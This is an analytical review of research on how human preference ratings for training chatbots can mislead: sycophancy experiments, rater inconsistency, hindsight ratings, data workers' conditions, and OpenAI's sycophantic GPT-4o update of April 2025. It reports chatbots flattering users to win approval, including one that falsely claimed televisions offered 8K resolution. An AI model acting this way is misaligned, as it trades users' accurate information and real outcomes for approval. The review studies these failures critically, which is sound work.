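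Chatbot Arena fits their argument less well. Its gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims is the largest the paper lists for any kind of claim, although it may rest on little more than 100 comparisons. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge replies to their own messages, so the gap is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when the belief is their own. Comparing the three datasets isn't a clean test of this, because they also differ in their topics, instructions and answers.

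Experiments with live users provide more direct evidence, and several teams have run them since OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with real ones. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher.

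In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that it had given the most useful advice. Asking raters which AI was more useful might therefore produce different labels from asking which one they would like to keep talking to.

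More sycophancy doesn't always bring higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. On a scale of 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. Satisfaction was no higher with the sycophantic versions than with the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable. On three tests where a neutral model would side with the user half the time, the ordinary version did so 72% to 80% of the time.

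In a separate test with repeated pressure from a simulated user, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. The participants discussed contested policies rather than these factual questions, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred errors. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary agreement and tone separately, so the objective version may have lost points for sounding cold. If so, a developer could make it warmer without making it less accurate.

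Whether people welcome agreement also depends on their circumstances. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT. Some people complained that constant praise wasted their time or fed their anxiety, while others who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought reassurance. People who post about flattery on Reddit aren't typical users, so the study shows a range of reactions but not how common each one is. A user's distress may also be absent from the text, in which case the reward model can't predict which reaction the user will have.

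### Users and people who read the conversation later

Developers often ask people to rate conversations they took no part in. These raters can read every message and still not know whether the user was bored, in a hurry or disappointed. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared ratings from users with ratings from outsiders. People acted out emotional situations in 1,920 conversations with four chatbots and then rated the conversations. Three outside workers later read and rated each one.

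The outsiders' ratings of individual conversations correlated at only 0.32 (1 is a perfect match) with those of the people who had taken part. The participants' ratings also revealed differences between chatbots that the outsiders' ratings did not. The researchers could distinguish only one chatbot from the rest using the outsiders' ratings.

Much of this gap may come from careless or inconsistent outsiders rather than from anything only the participants could know. The outsiders barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.11), and the researchers had already rejected a quarter of the assignments, partly because of rushed or contradictory answers. GPT-4's ratings of the same conversations, made with detailed instructions, correlated at 0.58 with the participants' ratings, so the text must have contained more information about the participants' reactions than the human outsiders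 used. Better instructions or more careful raters might recover some of it.

Other differences depend on the user's own tastes. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations in which a user and an outside rater disagreed sharply. They disagreed mainly because they differed in their patience with long or short replies. The outside raters also missed some replies that users had found impolite or out of date.

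Outside raters match users' ratings much better on simple requests. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people gave Amazon's Alexa a series of set tasks and rated its replies. Outsiders' ratings of single replies correlated with the users' at 0.76. When both groups rated the whole interaction so far, the correlation fell to 0.36. Outsiders can easily see whether Alexa carried out a command, but they have more trouble seeing how a user feels after several exchanges. Eight users are too few to show how far this pattern extends.

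### Judging before and after the outcome

Even the user may not know at the end of a conversation whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this makes immediate ratings easy to corrupt. A user who rates advice straight away has to predict its results, and the advice itself affects that prediction. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can therefore get higher ratings by raising the user's expectations, whether or not it improves the outcome.

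One proposal is to collect ratings in hindsight, after raters have seen the results. In practice, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating a product's features won't improve the simulated product. But a simulator with a consistent error would still distort the ratings. If it wrongly treated every expensive television as reliable, for example, training would reward recommending expensive ones.

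Liang and colleagues tested the idea by having 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants shopped for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot. They then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something learned whether it met the requirement, and then everyone gave a second rating.

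| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Raters found the two chatbots equally good before they learned the outcome. Afterward, the same people lowered their ratings of the first chatbot by more than a point, although its words hadn't changed. One version trained on immediate ratings had falsely told a shopper that two televisions offered 8K resolution.

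A language model playing the shopper produced the training labels, so the experiment tested how people judged the finished chatbots but did not test training on human hindsight. The task also had an unusually clear outcome, which participants learned within minutes. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and other events will affect the result.

Ratings from a real product show a similar difference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could lead users to adopt false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice in a way that didn't reflect their values, and these users often expressed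 regret. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still believed it.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of learning the outcome, because it uses different conversations and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't make harmful answers of this kind much more or less common, so users' short-term approval had not produced a strong preference for them in that model.

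Hindsight is less useful when no outcome can show whether the advice was good. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive stocks before and after talking to an AI. For half of them, the AI tailored its arguments to their background and values, while its recommended ranking and evidence stayed the same. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and rankings moved towards the AI's. Participants reported feeling more influenced but did not rate the AI's quality, correctness or trustworthiness any differently. Those ratings would therefore not train a reward model to favour or discourage the tailored arguments, even though the arguments changed people's decisions.

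## Repeated ratings by the same person

Differences in background might explain why two raters disagree about an answer, but not why one rater judges the same answer differently a few days later, because age, nationality and religion rarely change that quickly. Something else must have changed, such as the rater's mood, attention or tiredness, or the other answers on the screen. Repeated ratings also test the assumption behind every preference label that the rater had a preference to record.

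### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have doubted this assumption for sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often barely related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic later described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die.

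Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to RLHF. They argue that a constructed preference contains some information about a rater's values, because it reflects a consideration the rater cares about, while a non-attitude contains none. They concede that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. The Bradley-Terry formula suits this case. The danger is greater when something irrelevant, such as the wording of a request, pushes most raters the same way.

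Repeated ratings may not reveal that a rater has misunderstood a criterion. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give consistent ratings even if the developer meant "easy to act on".

### The same comparisons three days later

The most direct test is to show people the same pair of answers again after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about people, did this with ten participants. After three days, they preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain this gap, but the researchers still used only the "much better" labels to test models.

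With 68% of repeated choices matching, the participants behaved roughly like people who pick their usual favourite four times out of five. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability p, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8.

Two people with identical preferences and the same amount of wavering would also agree only 68% of the time. In the RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, agreement ranged from 63% to 77%. Much of the disagreement between raters could therefore come from wavering rather than different values. But the tasks differed, and ten people are too few to settle the question.

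Consistency also depends on what people judge. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments of spoken descriptions of video. Cohen's kappa for overall quality was 0.72 in Italian and 0.80 in German, and for errors of grammar or fluency it was 0.56 to 0.72. It was only 0.29 for poor descriptions of characters and 0.04 for "contextual gap", a more subjective error. Each language apparently had only one annotator, and kappa can be low just because a category is rare.

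### Looking for repeats in existing data

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public ones for accidental repeats and near-repeats. One was PRISM, in which people scored answers in their own conversations. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100.

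Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted texts as similar if they had a similarity score of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called one person's ratings of two similar texts inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more.

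By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The paper reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and concludes that inconsistency is routine rather than caused by a few unreliable people.

That 56% probably reflects people's preferences between different answers rather than inconsistency in their ratings. An appendix repeats the PRISM analysis with a much larger pool, in which 43,933 pairs pass the same 0.9 threshold and 55% of them are inconsistent. The median of 56% fits this pool much better than the original 683 pairs. More than 26,000 pairs in the larger pool have identical prompts. PRISM participants seldom sent the same message twice, so most of those 26,000 must be different answers to one message, and a 15-point gap between two different answers is just a preference.

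The paper reports an average gap of 23.7 points for PRISM. If 80% of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by more than 58 points on average to produce that figure.

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs were exact repeats, with identical prompts and identical answers. All but one of the rest had identical prompts but different answers, so the rater may have been reacting to a real difference between the answers.

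### Identical answers with different scores

Of those 65 pairs, 44 also came from the same AI model. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by the most likely explanation.

| Explanation | Cases | Example of an AI reply | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite response to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
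| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a good person can't lead an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting are hard to explain by the rater's opinion of it. Opinion could explain the scores for the neutral answer about West, because the rater could have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

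Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases in this classification, but all 44 already had a gap of at least 15 points, so this figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the cases by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each exchange. For greetings, they answered no. All 18 cases of small talk became non-attitudes, while none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based cases did. They treat this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but their sorting method partly guarantees it. Only four cases concerned contested values, although they argue that the problem matters most for such judgements.

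### What else was on the screen

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 pairs as ratings from different occasions, but PRISM's design makes this doubtful. After the first exchange, participants scored two answers from the same model at a time, so two identical answers could have appeared side by side.

If they did, the two scores don't show a change over time. A participant may have marked down the second copy because it added nothing, or may have moved only one of the sliders. Four of the nine PRISM cases printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider might have produced if it started in the middle.

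People rarely seem to give very different ratings to identical responses on the same screen. In the cases that Kirk and colleagues checked, the median gap was one point, and one person rated three copies of a greeting 97, 93 and 97. A search for gaps of 15 points or more would find the exceptions.

The three scores for "Hello" must come from at least two screens, since no screen showed more than two answers from the same model, so the other answers on screen may have been different. A rater could reasonably give a plain greeting 100 when the other replies are broken and much less when one of them is charming. The earlier conversation may have differed too, because the researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model but not the messages that came before. A reply like "How can I help you today?" could deserve a lower score halfway through a conversation than at the start.

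PRISM gives each exchange its own identifier, so researchers could count how many of the 44 pairs appeared on the same screen. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that number. Their examples show that people can give the same text very different scores, but not how often this happens when everything else stays the same.

### Similar requests that deserve different scores

The PluriHarms result has a different weakness. All 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of requests. To create the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They kept at most two versions of each, so two similar requests may be versions of the same original that were written to differ in harm.

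Ghafouri and colleagues took this into account in a closer analysis. One researcher decided that three pairs made the same request in different words and that the two requests in each of the other four pairs should receive different scores. For the first three pairs, the team counted a person's ratings as strongly inconsistent if the two scores differed by more than 30 points. For the other four, it counted them as strongly inconsistent if the supposedly milder request scored more than 15 points higher.

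| Subject of the two requests | Expected to be more harmful | Average scores | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Neither | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | Neither | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | Neither | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First (younger children) | 86 and 80 | 3% |
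| School records | Second (more personal details) | 28 and 51 | 7% |
| A story about cruelty to a cat | Second (more graphic) | 68 and 74 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second (no stated safety purpose) | 63 and 68 | 11% |

The headline figure of 35.7% does not account for these expectations. A rater who scored the two requests about school records at 28 and 51 would count as inconsistent, even though the researchers thought the second request was worse. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, the rater likewise gave the higher score to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

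In the closer analysis, 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. In the most extreme case, a rater gave one reactor request 100 and the other 0. Both requests involve manipulating boron levels and disabling safety systems, but one includes ignoring alarms and the other includes maximising power output. A rater without technical knowledge might mistake the request about power output for ordinary engineering.

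The reactor pair is still useful because raters as a group scored one version 15 points higher. If the requests are equivalent, the wording shifted ratings in the same direction, so collecting more ratings would not remove the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested two pairs of reworded requests on 15 new participants, and average scores differed significantly for only one pair.

### Inconsistent raters or lenient ones

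Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of requests, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgement of whether the request is harmful. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, one not based on repeated ratings.

The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as they would across requests picked at random. A low ratio means the rater scored the theme's requests similarly, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences.

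But the requests within a theme vary in how harmful they are. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones can have a higher ratio than someone who rates every one of them 90. The measure may therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency.

Raters with below-median ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average than other raters, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. The limits of the scale could explain part of this link.

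Suppose a lenient rater rates five serious requests on one theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five harmless requests 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A harsher rater sees the same differences but adds 40 points to every rating. The scale stops at 100, so all five serious requests get 100. For the serious theme, the lenient rater's ratio is about 0.2 and the harsh rater's is zero, although both are equally sure of their views.

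The effect depends on which requests belong to themes. If the five harmless requests also formed a theme, the harsh rater's ratio for that theme would be about 0.45, and the two raters' averages would be nearly the same. The ceiling can therefore explain the link only if the themes mostly contain requests that harsh raters score near 100. An analysis that left out scores near either end of the scale would help to show whether the ceiling explains the link.

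The 18.6% figure is also uncertain, because it may combine two results. In the appendix's simulation, which drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%. If the 18.6% figure does combine them, dropping the inconsistent raters alone would change about 11% of verdicts.

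Some verdicts are bound to change when only the harsher raters decide, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. These changes don't show which verdicts are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

Developers couldn't easily screen for these raters in advance, because none of the recorded traits, including age, education, politics and several psychological measures, significantly predicted a rater's ratio. In the statistical model, the theme accounts for about half of the variance left after those traits, and lasting differences between raters account for only about 11%. This supports the claim that a few bad raters aren't to blame, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some themes contain a wider range of requests than others.

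Other results from the same dataset suggest that many raters do have stable standards. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. The person's 100 ratings couldn't have helped if the other 50 were random. Some of the improvement may come from learning how harsh each person is, but harshness is also a stable trait.

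### Whether raters were just inattentive

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain why raters contradict themselves, though raters who skim or click carelessly would do so even if they had firm preferences. They report that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content.

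The reply is only partly convincing. An attention check catches someone who isn't reading at all, but it can miss a lapse on a single item. The pattern across content types in PRISM is also weak evidence, because the researchers used the content to classify the cases.

The pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms provide better support. Only 5% of raters gave very different scores to the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, compared with 22% and 24% for the security and reactor requests. Random clicking alone should produce similar rates across the pairs. However, technical requests take more effort to read, so people who skim would make more mistakes on them. Inattention and constructed preferences are hard to separate here, because a rater who skims is also more likely to react to an alarming word.

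### Tiredness during a session

A rater's attention can also change over a working day. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects this kind of labelling, so they relied on survey research. One study found severely altered answers late in a task, and another linked fatigue to answers people give to reduce the work ahead. Tired people may also pick the same option every time or settle for the first acceptable answer.

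The closest evidence from labelling comes from the layout experiment by Kern and colleagues. Workers found less on their second pass through the tweets, and tiredness is one possible reason.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that raters may start out unfamiliar with a task and learn it through repetition, so their later labels could be better. Fatigue can have the opposite effect, so a change between the start and end of a session may reflect both. Researchers could look for such changes by repeating some comparisons at different points in a session, but they would need other evidence, such as the effect of a break, to separate learning from fatigue.

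Developers can randomise the order of items so that the same ones don't always come last. This stops tiredness from putting particular items at a disadvantage, but the data still include judgements made by tired raters.

### The hypothesis that strain biases labels

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions have a more lasting effect. They define a "rater state shift" as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition, including emotion and attention, during the work. It becomes a "rater state confound" when a label reflects that condition instead of a stable judgement about the answers. If many raters work under the same conditions, their labels may shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift.

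They describe two ways this could happen. Workers might move between reviewing disturbing material and comparing chatbot answers, often for the same contractor, and carry the strain from one job to the other. The comparisons themselves might also expose them to distressing material.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a sign to look for in trained models, a style of reply they call "survival level emotional authenticity". It combines strong emotional validation with other features of wording, structure and safety. Standard sentiment tools could miss it because they may rate both a therapist's measured reply and an instantly validating one as positive. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their measure to be reliable or valid.

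Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and propose an audit of publicly available models and a pilot study, but they report no tests. Testing some of the predictions would require companies' private data. Even if the audit found the predicted style, strained raters might not be the cause, since calm raters may also reward warm, validating replies, and developers may ask for them. The proposed bias differs from sycophancy because it doesn't require the reply to agree with the user's beliefs, but both could make a chatbot more validating.

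A more direct test would be to have the same people judge matched sets of answers after ordinary work and after distressing work, in random order. Existing datasets can't replace this experiment because they often lack reliable rater identifiers and usually don't record what raters saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

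## Evidence from rating work and deployed products

Companies that buy ratings could record details that public datasets lack, such as how long a rater had been working and what they had just read, but they publish very little of this. Outsiders know about commercial rating mainly from workers who talk to researchers and journalists, from leaked instructions, and from a few posts in which companies explain their mistakes.

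### Time limits, changing rules and unfamiliar subjects

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. Some rated chatbot answers, while others rated search results, moderated content or wrote text.

About 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them felt that it was often too short for accurate work. One worker described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former worker on Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, said that some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished.

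| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How clear are the standards for staying in good standing? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you aren't trained for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least monthly 37%, never 13% |
| Do you skip or pass on tasks because the time is too short? | At least occasionally, over 60%; frequently every week, 33% |

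Time pressure, like tiredness, could push many raters towards answers that look thorough at a glance. Skipping may also distort the labels, because the people most willing to rush then rate the longest answers. These are inferences from how the work is set up, as the study has no labels for comparing hurried judgements with careful ones.

Payment rules can also influence what a rater reports. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. A worker running out of time had a reason to report a doubtful case as a success.

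Instructions also change during projects. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Raters answer different questions before and after a revision, so if a developer pools their labels for training without recording the version of the instructions, the criterion becomes hidden context.

In December 2024, Google changed its rule on when raters could skip prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their knowledge. Google replied that raters also judge style and format,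 which don't require expertise.

That defence works if Google separates judgements of style from judgements of content. In the ibuprofen case, a rater without medical training can fairly say that answer A is easier to follow. But if the developer then merges this judgement into one overall preference, A is labelled the better answer without anyone having checked the doses. A developer could use the raters' notes to discount such labels, but Google didn't explain what it does with the notes.

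A company can also waste the expertise it has. A business specialist on Outlier reported that a reviewer without a business background had marked their answer down. Managers often advised workers to raise their average score by doing more tasks instead of appealing, because appeals took too much labour. A rater in that position learns to write what reviewers accept.

Accuracy targets may have a similar effect. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers that came up. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported the same target for content moderators there, along with new limits on how many questions they could ask one another. When a judgement is subjective, accuracy can only mean matching somebody else's answer, so raters who want to keep their jobs have a reason to predict that answer instead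 of giving their own. Limiting questions keeps raters' labels more independent but makes it harder for them to settle what an unclear rule means.

### Who takes the work, and in what state

Pay affects who applies for rating work and how many other jobs raters hold, though low pay doesn't prove that their labels are poor. The median wage in the union study was $15 an hour, and over half of the respondents had at least one other job. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work.

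Some specialised work pays far more. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a page on a commercial job board, listed advertised rates in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. A developer who reports only that "medical experts" rated the answers therefore leaves out a lot about who those experts probably were. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do the work after a full-time job.

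The last group may well be tired when they rate. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, includes an interview with a marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who was also tired when she rated. The data company Mercor had cancelled her first project within days. When it offered her another on a Sunday evening, she signed up and worked until she had to sleep. She judged chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

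The union study also bears on Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that strain from disturbing material carries over into ratings. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content, but 62% of respondents had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1% had a limit on their time with such content. One contractor on Google projects described queues of tasks involving suicide and child abuse, with no debriefing. Some raters are therefore exposed to disturbing material, but the study did not measure whether this changed their later judgements.

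It is unclear how common any of this is. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, which probably reached more dissatisfied people than a random sample would have. Some figures are also inconsistent or loosely described. The study calls the 31% who had been suspended "nearly a quarter", and its headline claim that 87% "regularly" get tasks they aren't trained for seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". In the same survey, 46% said it happened at least weekly. Accounts like these are most useful as evidence that a rule or practice exists, especially when a journalist has seen the relevant document.

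Companies' own descriptions of rating work can be just as selective. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, names the firms that managed its raters, Scale AI and Translated. It describes round-the-clock support at Scale AI and an anonymous hotline for concerns. A former Outlier worker in the union study was suspended without pay for three months and received what sounded like an automated reply. Both accounts could be true, because the hotline may not have helped every worker who needed it.

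### Inside an OpenAI rating project

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes leaked instructions for contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The contractors read a prompt from a real user's conversation, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. According to the instructions, answers should be accurate, natural and "appropriately warm", and contractors should avoid rewarding sycophancy or answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

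The summary records how the rater understood the request, so a developer could separate disagreement about the request from disagreement about the answer. For example, if two raters disagree about the ibuprofen answers, their summaries might show that one thought the woman wanted a quick decision and the other thought she wanted an explanation.

Raters in the project sometimes see a panel above the prompt that summarises what ChatGPT has stored about the user, including what they have used it for and where they may live. Raters may also see less than the user typed, because OpenAI first runs conversations through a filter that removes personal details. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can remove too much or too little. If it deleted a detail that the answer depended on, a well-tailored answer could look presumptuous to the rater. Raters also choose their tasks from a dashboard, so the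 people who judge medical questions may be those who like them, whether or not they know any medicine.

AI may have produced some of these ratings. In a second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) writes that several contractors were dismissed from OpenAI projects for having AI do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) summarises the leaked rules. Reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI themselves, including grammar and translation tools, or AI detectors, which the rules call unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work.

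One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using chatbots to do the work, but the number who went undetected is unknown. The undetected raters' labels would enter the data as human judgements while reflecting an AI model's preferences. They might also make the data look better, since AI judges are often more consistent than people. Checking for speed doesn't distinguish people who skim from people who paste the task into a chatbot, because both finish early.

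### Survey, rulebook or both

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is both a kind of survey, because it gathers and combines people's judgements, and a kind of content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. If 30% of raters disagreed with the majority on a question, a pollster would treat that as a finding about the population, while the manager of a moderation team would conclude that those raters need retraining.

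One study of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) and product documentation from 2017 onwards traced how the stated reasons for design choices changed. It focused on how developers select and instruct raters. It concludes that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge disagreements, so the resulting preferences are neither free-form nor pluralistic.

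Current RLHF projects fall short of established survey standards in four respects. The first is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative". The second is the definition of the population. RLHF developers may never say whom their raters represent, whereas a pollster has to say whether 1,000 respondents represent voters or all adults. The third and fourth are how developers combine the answers and how they interpret the result. When RLHF is viewed as content moderation, the problem is that the rules end up inside the trained model, where outsiders can't easily examine them.

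A developer that hires raters to apply its own written policy, rather than to survey opinion, can reasonably treat disagreement as error when the rule is as specific as a ban on weapons instructions. It then matters little whether the raters resemble the public. The case is weaker when the policy requires something "appropriately warm", because raters have to decide what that means. A developer that defends its ratings this way also can't claim that the model has learned human preferences rather than the company's.

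D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether deployed models serve people with different values. They studied public documents, which is a suitable way to assess disclosure but can't show what OpenAI records privately. Their close reading covers only one company.

Developers that publish details about their raters don't necessarily link those details to individual labels. OpenAI asked its raters about their backgrounds in a voluntary, anonymous survey for its 2022 InstructGPT paper, and 19 of them answered. Such a survey can describe a workforce, but nobody can use it to check whether older and younger raters preferred different answers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, reports that practitioners are increasingly aware of the need for diverse raters and that some have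 drafted guidelines on pay and working conditions. However, no developer named here says publicly that it stores the time limit, the version of the instructions and the rater's background with each label for its main chatbot.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Ordinary users decide for themselves whether to rate an answer, when to do it and by what standard. OpenAI discovered one consequence of this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it markedly more sycophantic. The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

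OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

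For example, suppose the main signal scores an answer that corrects the user 0.3 higher than one that agrees, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. The correction scores higher overall as long as the thumbs signal has less than 37.5% of the total weight. At equal weights, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher, and strong optimisation can turn that small difference into a marked tendency to agree with users.

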